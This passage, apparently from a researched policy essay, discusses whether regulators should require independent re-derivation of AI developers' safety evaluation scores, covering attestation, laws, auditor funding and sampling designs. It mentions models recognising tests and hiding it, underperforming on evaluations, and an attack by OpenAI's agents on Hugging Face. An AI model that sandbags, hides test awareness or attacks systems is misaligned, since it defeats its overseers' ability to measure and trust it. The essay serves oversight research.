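No tool worked reliably across the four sets. The BBH results are less impressive than they look, because the first word of a prompt in that set almost gave away the answer. Donnelly and colleagues studied only one artificial model, and its cues were fairly obvious. Test recognition would probably be harder to detect in a more capable model that had learned to hide it. For now, an auditor who looks inside a model and finds no sign of test recognition has only weak evidence that there was none.

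Access to people and training records can support claims that internal measurements cannot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see training data, source code, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Apollo planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training had rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone could detect reasoning that led to such behaviour. A training record that shows a reward for hiding information would be evidence even if the finished model passed every test.

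### Proof that a stated program ran on a stated model

A developer may refuse to share its weights, and an evaluator its test questions. Computer scientists have proposed ways for each to check the other's claims without seeing this material.

One method runs the test in a secure area of a chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single weight. The evaluator does the same for the test program and questions. The chip loads everything into protected memory, calculates the fingerprints, runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints to the result. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

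The other method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular calculation produced a particular result without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the chip. South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to evaluation scores in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is impractical for long tasks on the largest models. Secure chips are much faster, but users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

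Either kind of proof would show which version of the software and the model produced the reported score, and whether anyone had edited the result. If the developer's public service used the same system, customers could confirm that they were getting the tested model and not a later one.

The developer could still choose which genuine results to submit. If a borderline model has a one in four chance of passing each time, it has a 76% chance of passing at least once in five runs. The evaluator therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and supply the random numbers that determine the model's choice of tokens, so that the developer can't try many sets of random numbers and submit the best result.

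A proof of execution also does not show that the test measures the right thing. The chip would have signed METR's inflated time horizons, because the program did calculate them. Similarly, it could have signed accurate laboratory readings from Volkswagen's diesels. It would also record a low score from a model that had recognised the test. Attestation is most useful once an independent team has examined the test program and rebuilt its grader, because it can then show that the developer used the version the team approved.

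## Should AI regulators require it? Laws, proposals and objections

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States clearly requires anyone to re-derive a developer's test results. Most only require disclosure from the developer. The few that involve outside evaluators give little detail about how thorough the check should be.

### What the law requires now

The EU has the strongest powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. It could use these powers to commission a re-derivation, but is not required to.

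Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. They also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples are too few to check a grader, because even if it marked all five correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

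California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In September 2026 the state added two laws on auditors. The first, SB 813, directs a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier draft defined an AI audit as a check on whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's testing procedures without recalculating any scores.

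The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.

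New York's RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, but later amendments rewrote the Act along the lines of SB 53. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees.

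| Law or agreement | What it provides for | Grade of checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations by the AI Office or its experts | Any grade, at the office's discretion |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests, with exceptions, and samples of results | Fresh measurement |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework | None required |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for designating IVOs | None required |
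| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Unclear; document review might be enough |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | None required |
| White House accord | External auditor | Unclear, and voluntary |

California Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that build the most powerful models, and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The definition of an adequate audit matters more for re-derivation, because an evaluator could work inside a company for months and still only read documents.

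Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress, federally licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would assess the largest developers every six months. The bill would also ask a federal centre to develop evaluation standards, which could specify when an IVO has to recalculate a result.

### Assurance levels, licensed verifiers and a replication score

Brundage and colleagues define AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an auditor takes on trust. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

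They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, as well as validate the company's. Audit procedures should be reproducible wherever possible, and a conclusion should lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A law requiring AAL-2 would give auditors much of the access they need for re-derivation, but it would have to require the re-derivation separately.

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, proposed the independent verification organization (IVO) model. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. Licensed private bodies work out technical criteria and check whether a company has met them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments cannot keep up with the technology and that nobody should trust companies to grade their own work.

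Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think its design lags behind the enthusiasm for it. Under their proposal, an IVO writes a plan before testing begins, and a neutral arbitrator settles disputes over access. A finding applies only to a particular version and use of a system. If the company withholds something essential, the IVO can report that the evidence is insufficient, so the company can't improve its result by refusing access. They also propose a reserve fund for replication and retesting, which neither the companies that pay into it nor the original evaluators could veto. The fund comes close to a permanent budget for re-derivation, though "replication" could again mean rerunning the same code.

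That word causes a similar problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the published frameworks of 12 developers. A company can meet its replication criterion either by having outsiders repeat the company's own risk assessments or by outsourcing the assessments altogether. A company that outsources them could get full marks without anyone recalculating its own figures. Even so, Anthropic scored only 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and five companies zero. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. These grades are for written promises, and some companies have allowed outsiders more than they promised.

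### The case for a mandate

A developer chooses its tests, writes the grader and decides which of the model's attempts to exclude. It also earns money from releasing the model, which a high score for dangerous capability could block. This can bias the results even if nobody cheats, because staff have more reason to look for a bug behind a surprisingly high score than behind a reassuringly low one.

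If checks are voluntary, a developer can invite reviewers only when it expects a good result, and reviewers who want to be invited back may soften what they write. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A developer that volunteers for a demanding check also delays its own release while its competitors release their models, whereas a mandate would impose the same delay on all of them.

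Document review is a poor substitute for recalculation. It would probably have missed both METR's coding mistake and the LOCTA error, which recalculation would have had a good chance of exposing.

Expecting a check may also make developers more careful, as the NRC's attention to small errors apparently did at Combustion Engineering. An AI developer that expected an outsider to regrade its transcripts would probably regrade some of them first. This extra care could be the main benefit, but it is the least well measured.

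### Time, people and secrets

The most practical objection is that there isn't time to do it before a model is released. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months without recalculating anything, and the re-derivation of Combustion Engineering's STRIKIN-II code took about two person-years. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. A regulator that started a re-derivation when the developer announced a model would either delay the release by months or get the result after it.

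Checking the grader and statistical program before a model is ready would avoid most of this delay. Early checking works less well for the harness, which developers may have to adapt to each model's tools and reasoning settings, and for tests that need new tasks because models have learned to recognise the old ones.

Computing can be expensive too, although refitting a curve needs only an ordinary computer. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An evaluator without a large budget may therefore depend on the company it evaluates for tools as well as data.

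Scarce expertise is a harder problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many of these evaluators know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may overlook the same things. A mandate could also take up time they would otherwise spend inventing better tests.

But re-derivation can draw on a wider range of people than the rest of an AI evaluation. A programmer who has never worked on AI can reimplement a scoring rule, and a medical statistician can recalculate a confidence interval. Other tasks, such as marking a model's answers about viruses, still need specialists. To find out who is competent, a regulator could adapt a forensic laboratory practice that Kalkar and colleagues recommend, in which examiners receive test cases without knowing they are tests. The regulator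 would plant known errors in an evaluation and count how many each team found.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because of the same shortage of standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber argued that the field has no objective way to judge auditors. This is a good reason to be cautious about audits that pronounce a model safe, but a weaker objection to re-derivation, where the developer's own specification supplies the standard. The regulator would mainly have to decide how large a disagreement must be to require an explanation.

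The security risk also depends on the material being checked. Model weights are very valuable to thieves, and transcripts of a biological weapons test could be dangerous in themselves, so each additional copy increases the risk. However, a statistician can refit METR's curve from a table of task lengths, passes and failures, which contains neither weights nor dangerous instructions. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team work at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on the evaluators and restrictions on copying. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but cannot eliminate it, so regrading the most hazardous tests might have to remain a government task.

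### Who pays the checker?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the safety of packages of loans. If an agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects competing AI auditors to behave the same way, offering speed and low prices while doing the minimum the government requires.

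SB 813 addresses the most direct financial conflict of interest. When the agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), it must consider whether they refuse any payment that depends on their findings. IVOs may still accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, so they can lose a customer by being strict.

A stronger remedy is to stop the company from choosing its own checker. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund that selects and pays assessors, who would rotate between companies. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. If a person-year costs $500,000, this would pay for 10 to 50 reviews the size of the STRIKIN-II one. Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory, like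 the fees drug companies already pay to support the FDA's reviews.

Scholl points out that assigning auditors at random, one way to stop companies shopping around, would remove the competition that is supposed to drive IVOs to improve their methods. Losing that competition is a serious drawback for designing new safety tests. It matters less for re-derivation, because the checker follows an existing specification and anyone with the data can confirm an error once it is found. The fund could pay a bonus for each confirmed error to encourage checkers to search thoroughly. A developer probably could not offer an IVO the same bonus under SB 813's criteria, because the payment would depend on the result.

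### False reassurance and blurred responsibility

People may treat a re-derived score as more conclusive than it is, because most will probably not ask whether the test measured the right ability or whether the model recognised it as a test. Requiring re-derivation could therefore make the public more confident in a weak safety case.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation produce a public statement in a fixed format, covering what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. After a re-derivation, the checkers could use it to state that they recalculated the score from stored attempts and did not assess whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Careful readers would understand this limit, but headlines might omit it.

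The law can also limit what a company gains from the reassurance. The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have given the maker of a certified model a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant to the case but not conclusive. The final wording suits re-derivation best, because confirming a calculation does little to show whether it was reasonable to rely on the test.

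A company can also come to rely on the outside check instead of its own. Some reactor vendors assumed that the NRC was verifying their codes for them, so its staff insisted that vendors remain responsible for their own calculations. An AI law could likewise require the developer to complete and sign off its own check before the outsider sees the data. If the outsider then found an obvious error, the regulator would know that the developer's check had missed it.

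Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This seems likely for interviews and advice, where the assessor needs willing employees. Someone recalculating a score needs complete records more than enthusiasm, but a company can still hand over records that are technically complete and almost unusable.

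### Four designs

A regulator that accepted the case for re-derivation could require it for every result, only for results near a limit, or for a random sample. Or it could start by requiring developers to report errors and keep their data.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer submits 100 results in a year, 10 of them close to a limit. An error large enough to reverse the decision occurs in one in 10 of the close results and one in 100 of the others, for an average of 1.9 such errors a year. Re-deriving a result takes four person-weeks and has a 70% chance of exposing an error if there is one.

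| Design | Results re-derived | Person-weeks | Serious errors found, on average | Person-weeks per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 100 | 400 | 1.33 | 300 |
| Results near a limit | 10 | 40 | 0.70 | 57 |
| Random sample of ten | 10 | 40 | 0.13 | 300 |
| Error reporting and data retention | 0 | 0 | Only those somebody happens to find | – |

Re-deriving every result finds the most errors and leaves the developer no way to steer the checkers. It also spends most of their time on results that are probably fine. Let $p$ be the chance that a result contains a serious error, $r$ the chance that re-derivation exposes it, $L$ the expected loss from a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of the check. A check is worth its cost when

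$$p\,r\,L > c$$

At $10,000 per person-week, $c$ is $40,000. If a wrong release adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, $L$ is $10 million. The expected benefit of checking one of the 90 distant results is then $0.01 \times 0.7 \times \$10$ million, or $70,000. On these assumptions, even the least promising checks are worth more than they cost, so cost alone is a weak reason to skip them. The shortage of qualified people is a better reason, because the same four weeks would yield ten times the benefit on a result near a limit.

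Checking near a limit is the most efficient design in the example, but the regulator has to define "near". It could use the size of past corrections. If corrections to similar tests have reached $d$ percentage points, and the developer must stay below a limit $T$, the regulator would re-derive every reported score between $T-d$ and $T$. That range depends on which errors count toward $d$. METR's projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had to rise by about half to reach the limit of 20 hours. If the regulator counted only METR's coding mistake, whose largest effect was about 20%, the projection would not have been near the limit. It would have been near if the regulator also counted decisions about cheating and faulty tasks, which had nearly doubled the model's measured horizon.

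A more basic weakness of the design is that the reported score determines whether anyone checks that score. A harness that severely impairs the model's performance, or a developer that deliberately understates the model's ability, can produce a result far below the limit, which nobody would then examine.

A random sample is inefficient at finding errors, but it does not depend on the reported score, and it is the only one of the four that can estimate how often results are wrong without much work. If checkers re-derived 30 randomly chosen results and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of errors they could detect would be about 10%. As at Darlington, the regulator should not reveal its choice until the developer has submitted everything. Kalkar and colleagues' plan for supervising IVOs combines random selection with checks on high-consequence evaluations and on cases that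 have prompted credible complaints.

Starting with error reporting and data retention costs the least and makes the other designs possible. Developers would keep the tasks, code, settings, transcripts and marks behind each result, and would report any correction above a set size. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a lack of reliable data impeded audits in Michigan. When the state's auditor general asked the unemployment agency for data on its automated system, the agency depended on an outside software company and failed to supply complete, credible data on time.

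An existing proposal covers only part of this. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a report commissioned by Newsom that recommended adverse event reporting for AI. A wrong test score might not count as an adverse event until it had contributed to harm. Retention also comes too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if a checker later finds a mistake.

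### What evidence would favour each design?

Whether regulators should require independent re-derivation depends mainly on how often serious errors occur, where they occur and how much it costs to find them. A regulator could learn a lot from a pilot that gave the same randomly chosen results to two teams.

Suppose that the first team finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. If the teams search independently, the total number of errors is roughly

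$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are common to both, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy errors and miss the difficult ones. Still, the estimate would be better evidence than the reactor vendors had for their belief that they caught 95% of their own mistakes.

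If the pilot showed that serious errors were about as common in results far from the limit as in results near it, the regulator should lean towards checking every result. In the example above, if one in ten results had been wrong regardless of distance from the limit, checking only those near it would have found 7% of the serious errors. Cheaper re-derivation would also favour checking every result. AI tools might make it cheaper, provided they do not make the same mistakes as the grader they are checking.

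If most corrections turned out to be small, that would favour checking results near the limit, since a small error cannot reverse a result far from it. A random sample would still be useful if error rates varied a lot between developers or from year to year. The regulator could also tell only some developers about the sampling in advance and compare their error rates with the others'. If the developers who were told made clearly fewer errors, that would show that the prospect of a check makes developers more careful. No one measured this effect in the nuclear power or medical cases.

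The pilot might instead show that the teams spent most of their time working out which version of the code had produced a score, as the statisticians who examined Duke's cancer predictors did. The regulator should then start with retention rules, because almost any other requirement would waste scarce experts' time on reconstructing records. California's criteria for IVOs are due at the start of 2028, and Illinois's annual audits begin that year, so both states have time to run a small pilot before they decide what an audit must include.
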